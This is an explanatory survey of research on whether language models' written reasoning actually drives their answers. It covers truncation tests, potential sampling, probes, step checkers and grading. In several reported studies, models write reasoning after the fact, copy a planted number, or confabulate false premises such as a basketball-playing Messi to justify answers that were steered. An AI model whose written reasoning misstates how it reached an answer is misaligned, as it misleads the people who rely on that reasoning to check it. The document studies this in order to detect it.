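In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) examined the internal workings of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family each supplied a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The models answered 100 estimation questions by choosing one of nine numbers. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that showed a low or a high number. The control prompt had X's in place of that number.

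All four models shifted towards the number. The options ran from the low number to the high one, so adding the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index. The index is 0.34 for the instruction-trained Qwen model, 0.25 for the base Qwen model, and less than 0.1 for both Llama models.

To find out which parts were responsible, the researchers treated each model as a network of components joined by connections. They proceeded in three steps:

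1. They measured how far the model's score for the correct option exceeded its score for the slot machine's number, with and without that number in the prompt.
2. They estimated how much each component or connection contributed to the change, and ranked them.
3. They kept the top-ranked parts as they were in the run with X's, gave all the other parts their values from the run with the number, and checked how much of the original lead returned.

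Connections explained the effect better than components. The best ranking of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the matching ranking of components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The score approaches 1 when a few parts restore most of the lead. Connections are finer units, so some advantage is expected. Still, the result gives little support for a single "anchoring component" that a developer could switch off.

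The routes were mostly the same for low and high numbers. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and a ranking made with low numbers worked almost as well for high ones. Instruction training changed the routes more than the size of the number did. For low numbers, the top 5% of connections restored 92% of the lead in the base Qwen model, but only 29% when the ranking came from its instruction-trained version. A repair designed for one version of a model might therefore fail after further training.

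These pathways may reflect copying as much as anchoring. The researchers measured how strongly the models favoured the slot machine's number relative to the correct answer, but a model can drift towards a number without favouring that exact option. Drifting towards the number and favouring it often occurred together, but the correlation was only 0.18 for the instruction-trained Llama model with high numbers. The models also answered with a single letter, so the experiment can't show how a stray number affects a written derivation.

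Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work by two of them, which found that models with low confidence were easy to anchor even when accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist. If this holds for reasoning models, anchoring should matter most for estimates, such as the number of walnuts in a jar or a cosine that the model can't calculate. A model that can easily work out 3 × 4 − 2 has little uncertainty about the answer, so a stray number should have little anchoring effect. If the model answers 9 anyway, copying is the more likely explanation, and the tester can check by changing Anna's age.

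## Testing whether the answer depended on the written reasoning

Changing Anna's age can show that it affects the answer, but not whether the written working played any part. The model might have settled on 9 before writing a word, or it might have picked up the 9 only in the last line. To tell these apart, a tester leaves the prompt alone and examines what the trace contributes. In rough order of cost, the tester can:

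1. cut the trace short and make the model answer at once
2. replace the trace with filler, such as dots, or with reasoning that leads to a different answer
3. have the model finish the trace many times from successive points, and count how often it reaches the same answer
4. look for the answer in the model's internal state before it writes anything

For the first three, the tester has to write part of the trace and have the model continue from there. The fourth requires access to the model's internal calculations. Most of the evidence comes from open models, many of them small, because the largest companies withhold their models' raw traces.

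### Cutting or replacing the trace

Suppose a model solves the pens problem with "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10". The tester keeps "3 × 4 = 12", adds "The final answer is", and lets the model fill in the number. If it writes 10, it didn't need to write out the subtraction. If it writes 10 even when the tester deletes the whole trace, it didn't need the trace for this problem. The same test works on the faulty solution. If the model answers 9 with no trace, it could already have given that answer before it wrote "after the loss 9 remain".

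In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran both kinds of replacement on five small non-reasoning models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. The models answered four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. For each of the 20 pairs of model and question set, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with "...". They also had GPT-5 edit the original reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of changed answers among the five models.

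| Question | Changed with "..." | Changed with contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Does the statement follow from the clues? | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 10–52% | 16–54% |

With the dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairs. The two exceptions, at 32% and 52%, were both on the sports questions. So the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning, but contrary reasoning could often overturn it. The dots test whether the model needs the trace, while contrary reasoning tests whether the trace can change its answer. On the anachronisms, a tester who used only dots would conclude that the trace hardly mattered, even though contrary reasoning would show it mattering a great deal.

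Yes-or-no questions make the dots test less informative, because a model that answers at random keeps its original answer half the time. Problems with numerical answers give a clearer result, since a model is unlikely to give the same number twice by chance. The prompts also contained four worked examples with reasoning, which may have helped the models answer without writing their own.

### The last number in the trace

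If the tester cuts the reasoning but leaves in the line with the result, the model can copy the result, and the test doesn't show whether the answer depended on the earlier steps.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, measured how strong this effect is in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. He took traces from school word problems that each model had solved, edited them, added the marker that normally comes before the final answer, and let the model write the answer. The table shows how often two of the models were right. (The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.)

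| What the trace contains | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps and correct result | 100% | 99.6% |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, correct result | 100% | 99.1% |
| Correct steps, wrong result | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Correct steps, cut before the result | 39.9% | 18.3% |
| No trace | 10.6% | 1.9% |

Changing the other numbers made almost no difference as long as the correct result was still there, and correct steps were almost no help when the result was wrong. Removing the wrong result raised Qwen's accuracy from about 8% to 40%, so the model had been copying a wrong number on problems it could otherwise have finished. About three quarters of the problems that the models solved only after this removal needed just one more arithmetic operation.

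In another test, Liu left the correct result in the trace and added a wrong number after it. Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. Qwen copied it in 89% of cases when it followed "the answer is" and 77% when it followed "actually it should be", but in only 45% when it stood alone and 21% when it followed "Note:". Qwen was therefore copying the last number that looked like an answer, not just the last number in the trace.

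Copying a result from the trace isn't a fault in itself, since a sound solution also ends by repeating its result. Liu also reports that when the models wrote freely, their answer matched the last number in their reasoning about 96% to 97% of the time, and 91% to 96% when the answer was wrong. He treats this as further evidence of the shortcut, but a model that made an ordinary mistake in its reasoning and then gave the result as its answer would produce the same match.

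The shortcut was much weaker in three other models. Gemma-2-2B copied the added number in 12% to 19% of cases, counting only problems where the method worked for that model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied it in about 10% of cases, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 5% to 32%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still copied it in 71% of cases, so learning to write longer traces had not removed the shortcut.

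Large reasoning models can have a similar weakness. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 the product 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which it could calculate correctly. They then gave it the problem again with its earlier trace, in which they had changed one digit of the result, from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. The new working reached the correct final addition,

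$$159{,}973{,}350{,}017{,}180 + 38{,}697{,}082,$$

and then gave the altered result, which is too large by exactly one million. A reader who checks only that the steps look right would have to notice one wrong digit in fifteen.

Cui and colleagues also changed one digit in the traces for six word problems. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit every time, OpenAI's o1 about a third of the time, and o3-mini never. Even when told in the prompt that the earlier thinking was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 adopted the digit about two thirds of the time. Six problems are too few to rank these models, which all date from early 2025 or before. The altered trace was part of the user's prompt, labelled as the model's previous thinking, so the experiment is closer to a hint test than to a test of whether a model depends on the trace it is writing.

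### How many steps matter

A tester can alter one step at a time instead of replacing the whole trace. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* and gave each step what they call a True-Thinking Score. Quanta Magazine reported from this work that between 30% and 60% of the thinking steps in leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answer.

To score a step, they cut the trace immediately after it, add "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives the same answer as it did after the full trace. They do this four times: with the step intact or altered, and with the earlier steps intact or altered. The alterations are small random changes to the numbers. If $P_{11}$ is the probability with everything intact, $P_{10}$ with only the step altered, $P_{01}$ with only the earlier steps altered, and $P_{00}$ with both altered, then

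$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|P_{11} - P_{10}| + |P_{01} - P_{00}|\bigr).$$

The first difference is large if the model needs the step even when the earlier ones are sound. The second is large if the step can lead to the answer even when the earlier ones are not sound. In an invented example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.10, the score is ½(0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. Here the model hardly needs the step when the earlier ones are sound, but the step can still lead to the answer when earlier numbers are wrong.

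Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were the model's own checks. In one example, the researchers changed earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. A line such as "let me verify this" is therefore weak evidence that a check affected the answer.

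The figure doesn't show that a solution would work without those steps, because the model has to answer immediately after each step being tested. Setting up the right equation at the start of a long solution may score close to zero even if later steps depend on it, because the model can't yet give the answer with or without it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, accuracy barely fell. This is some evidence, but the remaining steps may include the answer, and Liu found that some models need little else. A training experiment gives better evidence. After training on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote shorter solutions on MATH and still got 88% right. Zhao and colleagues describe these solutions as 66% shorter, but by their own figures the average length fell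 from 732 tokens to 488, a 33% reduction.

### The potential of a partial trace

All of these tests force an answer early or put something unnatural in the trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, instead keep the beginning of a trace and let the model continue normally. The *potential* of a partial trace is the probability that a completion from that point ends in the correct answer. For a prompt $x$, the part of the trace before token $t$, written $c_{<t}$, and the reference answer $a^*$,

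$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}; x) = P(a = a^* \mid x, c_{<t}).$$

Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the researchers sample $N$ completions and count:

$$\text{pot}_N(c_{<t}; x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[a^{(n)} = a^*\bigr].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if completion $n$ ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't.

In the following invented example, a model has written two solutions to the same problem, both with the correct answer. The tester samples 20 completions from each of five points.

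| Point in the trace | Solution A: correct completions | Potential | Solution B: correct completions | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 |
| One third through | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |
| Two thirds through | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |
| Just before the answer | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0 of 20 | 0.00 |
| Just after the answer | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

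In Solution A, something in the middle third made the problem much easier, and by the end the model was almost certain to reach the answer. In Solution B, the reasoning brought the model no closer to the answer. Solution B did reach the right number, but the model failed in all 20 fresh attempts from the line before the answer.

The counts give rough estimates. An estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11 with 20 completions and 0.04 with 128, the number Bachmann and colleagues normally use. Precise estimates require many tokens, because sampling $N$ completions from each of $K$ points in a trace of $T$ tokens takes about $NKT/2$ tokens. With 128 completions per point, 20 points and a trace of 10,000 tokens, examining one solution takes about 12.8 million tokens.

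#### The answer 80

Bachmann and colleagues found a real case like Solution B. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, answered a competition problem correctly with 80. Its long trace looks relevant at first, but the 80 doesn't follow from anything before it, and the model outputs an admission of this along with the answer. The potential stays flat through almost the whole trace and rises only at the guess. Qwen2.5-1.5B also produced a correct 80 unrelated to its earlier calculations, and the potential again rose late.

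The researchers suggest that the model guessed using the pattern that such problems usually have whole-number answers. That would explain why the guess was a whole number, but not why it was 80. The model probably hadn't firmly memorized the answer, because it would then have reached 80 often from the start. But it may have remembered the answer weakly, since Mang and colleagues found that a model can have the right answer among its 64 leading candidates without being able to produce it reliably.

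To count such cases, Bachmann and colleagues divided each correct trace into 20 parts and flagged it if the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point. On the 2024 AIME, this test flagged 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% from Qwen2.5-7B, 10% from Qwen3-0.6B and none from Qwen3-32B. On MATH-500, where the problems are easier, it flagged less than 2% of each model's correct traces.

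A late rise in potential doesn't always mean the model guessed. In one AIME problem, a woman walks 9 kilometres at different speeds and stops for coffee for the same time on each walk. A Qwen2.5 model set up the equations and solved them for her speed, but the potential rose only slightly. Most of the rise came when it worked out the length of the coffee stop and added it to the walking time, which most people would find easier than solving the equations. The earlier work supported this last step well, but the model often got it wrong. So a tester has to read the line where the potential rises as well as measure the rise.

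#### When the answer is wrong or unknown

The potential is defined using the correct answer, so it can't track a wrong one. Bachmann and colleagues track wrong answers with *stability*, which replaces the reference answer in the formula with the answer the model gave. In the faulty pens solution, the tester would count completions that end in 9. Stability can also be measured without an answer key.

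Stability stays low until the line where a number appears if the model picks that number up at the last moment, but it may be high throughout if the model takes the number from the prompt at the start. In the cosine problem, where the user suggested 4, most completions might end in 4 from the first token onwards, so a tester who looked only for late rises in stability would miss that the model took its answer from the prompt. High stability isn't a sign of a correct answer either. Bachmann and colleagues found that models could settle on wrong answers as early as on right ones.

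### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

If a model has settled on an answer before writing its reasoning, its internal state may contain a trace of that answer. Cox and colleagues looked for this trace at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the internal states for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of internal states. On new questions, they predicted the answer from how closely the state pointed along that direction. This kind of predictor is called a linear probe.

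Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 pairs of model and question set. They were weakest overall on the logic questions, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning raised accuracy on those questions by an average of about 10 percentage points, but it helped almost as much on the sports questions, where most of the probes were strong.

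Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the logic answers while writing. But in their dots test, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the correct logic answers. Perhaps the models did the remaining work after the point where the probe was applied, or stored the answer in a form the probe couldn't detect. A probe's poor accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the model has no answer yet.

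#### Steering the answer

A probe can predict the answer accurately even if its direction reflects something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered them towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the direction to the internal state at every token. For comparison, they steered with equal strength in random directions at right angles to the first.

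Pushing a model along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing it along random directions for every model and question set, and the gap was widest for the two largest models. Random pushes also changed many answers, up to about half, as expected if a hard enough push makes a model guess between yes and no.

Steering also shows what a model may write when its conclusion doesn't come from its reasoning. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer it then gave. The researchers call this confabulation, and it resembles the false cosine of 0.8. Another model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then judged that same statement implausible, so its premises were true but its conclusion didn't follow from them.

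These neat cases were a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as confabulation and 40 as a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises. The most common result, with 108 responses, was a combination of false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have been on the choice of "yes" or "no" rather than on any earlier commitment.

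The results may not apply to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the probes were much weaker on every set except the anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on all four sets. They suspect that the trace itself determines more of a reasoning model's answer, although a different steering method might have worked better.

### When an early answer points to a guess

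An answer can be independent of the written reasoning without being a guess, and the reasoning can still be valid. A good student may know at sight that 17 × 6 is 102 and still write out a sound multiplication. A model that does the same will answer 102 without written reasoning, its completions will nearly always end in 102, and a probe might find the answer before the first word. Keeping the answer when given contrary reasoning can also be a sign of competence, since a student who is sure of 102 should reject a faulty line that leads to 112.

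The tests become more useful in combination with a close reading of the line where the answer first appears.

| Answer without the trace | Completions from just before that line | The line itself | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Usually the same answer | Supported | The model could reach the answer without the trace, and also derived it |
| Same | Usually the same answer | Unsupported | The model had the answer early and wrote the working around it |
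| Different | Usually the same answer | Supported | The trace helped produce the answer |
| Different | Rarely the same answer | Supported | The last step was hard for the model |
| Different | Rarely the same answer | Unsupported | The model guessed at the end |

The last row describes the 80. The second row is less conclusive, because the model may have calculated or remembered the answer correctly and then explained it badly. Changing the numbers in the problem can help. If Anna has 5 boxes instead of 3, the correct answer rises from 10 to 18, and a model that calculates without writing the steps should answer 18 whatever its trace contains. If it still answers 9, and answers 7 when Anna is 7, it is taking her age as the answer. If the trace also has an unsupported line and the model gives the same answer without a trace, there is strong evidence that it had the number first and added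 the derivation afterwards.

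## Checking each step by program

Combining these tests with a close reading requires a person to judge whether a line is supported. For some problems, a program can make that judgment for every line of thousands of traces. The program must be given every quantity in the problem and the quantities each one depends on, and the trace must be in a format it can parse.

Ordinary word problems don't come with this information. For Anna's pens, somebody could write out the dependencies by hand: the total depends on the boxes and the pens per box, the remainder depends on the total and the loss, and nothing depends on her age. But a program would still have to work out which calculation "after the loss 9 remain" refers to, so a human or a model has to grade free text like this.

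The synthetic benchmark iGSM avoids both difficulties because a program generates the problems from a network of quantities and records which quantities depend on which. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used that record to check small models' traces step by step.

### The manatee problem

One of their problems gives four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
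- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, and every value is a whole number from 0 to 22.

| Name | Quantity | Calculation | Value |
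|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| A | Manatees per marsh | 3 + w = 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 39, and 39 − 23 = 16 | 16 |
| z | Organs per marsh | A × m = 336, and 336 − 14 × 23 = 14 | 14 |

None of the four facts gives the last two quantities. The solver has to work out that adding a manatee's ilea and salivary glands gives its number of organs, and that multiplying this by the number of manatees in a marsh gives the marsh's number of organs. The 2 walruses aren't needed for either calculation.

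The program accepts a trace if it passes four checks:

1. Every name that a step uses has a definition earlier in the trace.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes for it.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the third check, and adding the walruses to a manatee's organs would fail the second. Puduppully and colleagues also describe an error that is much harder to see. Suppose the fourth line were m = A + w. A and Q are both 21, so the sum is still 16 and the answer is still 14. Every number in the trace is right, but the step adds the manatees in a marsh to the ilea in a manatee. It fails the second check because the program compares the quantities, not their values.

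The step is defensible in this problem because the first fact makes A and Q equal, so a pupil who had noticed this could legitimately substitute one for the other. The checker does not allow that substitution. If the problem had instead given 21 salivary glands per manatee, the match would be a coincidence, and changing the number of ilea would show this. With 17 ilea there would be 20 manatees, so the wrong step would give 20 + 17 = 37, which is 14 modulo 23, while the right one would give 21 + 17 = 38, which is 15.

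### How often a right answer had an invalid trace

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on iGSM problems. The main model was trained only on valid traces with no unnecessary calculations. Its training problems needed at most 15 operations (the manatee problem needs 5). They then tested it on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 problems per level.

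| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that look sound on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 (12.5%) | 251 |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 (21.4%) | 328 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

The last column counts traces that parse, define each name before using it and do the arithmetic correctly, but contain an error that only a comparison with the problem reveals. These made up just over half of the invalid traces on the hardest problems. The checker attributed none of the failures in the table to wrong arithmetic, so checking only the arithmetic would have found almost none of these errors.

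In 377 of the 384, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer survived in one of four ways:

- In 234 traces, the step still produced the right value.
- In 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end, but the answer came out right anyway.
- In 4, no later step used the wrong value.

A model can use a wrong value in later steps and still reach the correct answer. In one output, the model had to total the animals in a national park and got 15 instead of 6, because it multiplied the number of each kind of exhibit by the number of animals in a different kind. The problem defines a second number as 5 more than this total and asks for 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the total is, so the result is still 9 × 5 = 45, which leaves the correct remainder of 22 when divided by 23.

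The 31.6% figure combines errors of very different seriousness. Some of the 234 steps with the right value may be defensible, like A + w in the manatee problem. Excluding all of them would reduce the share to 516 of 2,376, or 22%. Another 352 traces didn't parse, and in at least one of them the model had merely written a capital U where it had defined a small u.

The share of correct answers with a valid trace seems stable between training runs. It was about 68% for two models trained in the same way, although the first answered 58% of the hardest problems correctly and the second only 47%. Doubling the training raised the share to 71%. None of these models matched those of Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM and reported a correct answer with a valid trace on 77% of the hardest problems, compared with 40% for the main model here. A better-trained model might therefore produce fewer false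 positives.

### Training on the wrong traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces to see how much a model needs valid ones. In the swapped version, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. In the shuffled versions, they put all the tokens from the opening sentences of each trace in random order.

| Traces in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 23 |
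|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it correctly answered 82% of the problems within its training range. In one problem, an enclosure has 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, and the task is to find the total number of animals modulo 23. The total is 13 + 17 = 30, so the correct answer is 7. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all of which came to 0, and then answered 7.

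That 82% is less impressive because nearly half of the problems needed four operations or fewer, and a model trained to answer without any trace did slightly better. The small model could evidently solve short problems without writing out the steps, and the unrelated traces didn't help. At 23 operations, the model trained on those traces had an accuracy barely above 15%, roughly what a program would score by always answering 0, since any product containing a zero is zero. Earlier maze experiments from Kambhampati's laboratory had found that models trained on unrelated traces coped well with new types of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the new mazes, unlike the harder iGSM problems, didn't require longer calculations.

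The shuffled traces did help. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences, which scrambled about 21% of the tokens, did not change accuracy. Again no trace passed the checker, but this was almost inevitable because the model learned to begin with a scrambled block, which the program can't parse. The sentences after the block were well formed. In one solution from the 30% version, they used two values, 13 and 22, that the model had never derived in a readable sentence. Both values were correct and appeared in the scrambled block. The model seems to have used working in the block that a reader could not follow.

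A third experiment concerns valid traces that may make a model seem to plan more than it does. Ye and colleagues had taken their models' short solutions as evidence of planning, since the models calculated what the question needed and ignored quantities like the walruses. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces contained nothing unnecessary, compared with 99.9% for the main model. In 38% of those problems, there were no unnecessary quantities to leave out.

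They then changed the question in familiar kinds of problem and gave these to the main model. In training, the question had always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When asked for a manatee's salivary glands instead, the model sometimes went on to calculate the organs as well, while still ignoring the walruses. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with such extra steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Over 96% still had none, so the experiment weakens the argument for planning without refuting it. It does show that a trace can be free of unnecessary steps because the training examples were.

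### What the checker misses

The program checks which quantities a step combines, but not which operation it uses. In the manatee problem, a trace could multiply Q by w instead of adding them. It would get 21 × 18 = 378, which is 10 modulo 23, for organs per manatee, and then 21 × 10 = 210, which is 3 modulo 23, for organs per marsh. The trace would pass all four checks even though its answer is wrong.

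The main model made a similar mistake in a problem about an enclosure that held 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none, and 1 lizard with 8. It multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bone count and the number of lizards by the crocodiles' bone count, and answered 22 instead of 20. The checker passed the trace. At 20 operations, 124 of the 132 valid traces with a wrong answer contained mispaired products of this kind. A trace with such an error could also reach the correct answer, and the program would then miss a false positive.

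The zeros and the modulus have the opposite effect, making errors less likely to change the answer than in ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying by zero erases any earlier mistake, and with only 23 possible values, two unrelated quantities will often be equal. Because of this, and because the models were tiny and the text was synthetic, the 31.6% is not an estimate for commercial reasoning models, which Puduppully and colleagues say need direct tests. One place to start is GSM-Infinite, a similar benchmark built for larger models. It has the necessary record of dependencies but scores only the final answer.

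### Formal proofs

Research mathematics has no generator that records the dependencies, but an author can provide an equivalent record by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The definitions, the theorem and every step are written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the theorem's hypotheses or earlier results. Lean would reject Q × w in place of Q + w, but it would accept A + w if the proof used the fact that makes A and Q equal.

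Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step, so a reader should check that none remain. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems with Lean proofs of all ten, none containing "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

OpenAI's next large release was only partly formalised. On 6 October, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported Lean proofs for about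 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, and is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification.

Even for the formalised results, the kernel certifies only that the statement in the code follows from its hypotheses, not that it is the intended statement. If someone put the captain's age problem into Lean with the hypothesis that the captain's age equals the number of animals, Lean would accept a proof that he is 36, because the unsupported step is now an assumption. A person therefore has to read the formal statement and everything it assumes. OpenAI made this easier in August by listing the Lean names of its twelve main results. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, this gives a reader twelve statements to compare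 instead of 249 pages.

A correct statement with an accepted proof still doesn't show that the written derivation is valid, because the Lean proof may be a different one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

GPT-6 Astra was given a true claim about p(x) with a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the wrong proof and was told that it had "passed Lean" would wrongly believe that the proof was correct.

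Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function $N^{-1}F$ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires the first m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because its bound could be much larger than the paper's when the (m + 5)th derivative of F is very large. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different estimates by different arguments.

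Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean code and has to check the written argument.

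## Checking each step with human and model graders

Most derivations have neither a Lean proof nor a record of dependencies, so a person or another model has to grade them. Knowing the expected answer easily misleads either kind of grader, because comparing two answers is much less work than checking a page of physics.

### A grading procedure

1. Number the steps of the trace.
2. Hide the reference answer from the grader.
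3. Ask for the first false step, or "none".
4. Judge the final answer separately.
5. Settle disagreements without showing who proposed which label.

The wrong solution to the problem about Anna's pens has three steps: (1) 3 × 4 = 12, (2) after the loss, 9 remain, (3) the answer is 9. The grader should name step 2 as the first error. Step 3 repeats the wrong number but follows from step 2, so graders can reasonably disagree about whether it is also an error. Asking them to find only the first error avoids that disagreement.

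The instructions also have to define what counts as an error. If a trace correctly states that a probability is 7/22 but never derives it, a grader looking only for false steps will pass the trace, even though the step is unsupported. To detect guessed answers, graders should therefore also mark the first unsupported step, under a separate label.

Small changes to a model judge's instructions can greatly change its verdicts. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a model judge sorted 419 cases under four versions of its instructions, and its agreement with two human annotators ranged from 20.3% to 84.2%.

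Judging the answer separately keeps a faulty answer key from affecting the step labels and makes the key's faults easier to notice. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that model judges using reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers to factual questions and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Answers that don't match the key are therefore worth rechecking.

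Hiding the source of each label matters because the person who settles a disagreement may favour a colleague's label or their own. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the researchers resolved 12 disagreements in favour of the label they had already used. With 500 cases, that could raise the reported agreement by at most 2.4 percentage points, but the same rule could raise it by more in a study with more disagreements.

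### Labelling 237 physics solutions

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used much of this procedure in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* to test whether a reference answer helps a grader check reasoning. From Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that are hard even for leading models, they selected 99 physics questions that had no images, required several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. They used nine in a pilot study and dropped another 11 as ill-posed or ambiguous. One of the dropped questions, about metal fatigue, required a maximum number of load cycles. A million and ten million are both standard choices, so a model could make a reasonable assumption and still get the "wrong" answer.

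GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution in numbered steps to each of the remaining 79 questions, which gave 237 traces with no planted errors.

Each trace needed two labels: whether the final answer was correct, and which step, if any, was the first false one. Physicists labelled 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced labels of its own, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the whole exchange. The lead author then combined the physicists' labels with the models', without seeing which side had proposed which. The result was:

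- 130 traces with a correct answer and no false step
- 83 with a wrong answer
- 24 with a correct answer and a false step

#### Agreement on whether and where

The human and model graders agreed far more often on whether a trace contained an error than on where the error was. The pilot, in which six people labelled 18 traces, showed the same pattern.

| Question | Physicists and models | Pairs of people in the pilot |
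|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 79.3% | 85.9% |
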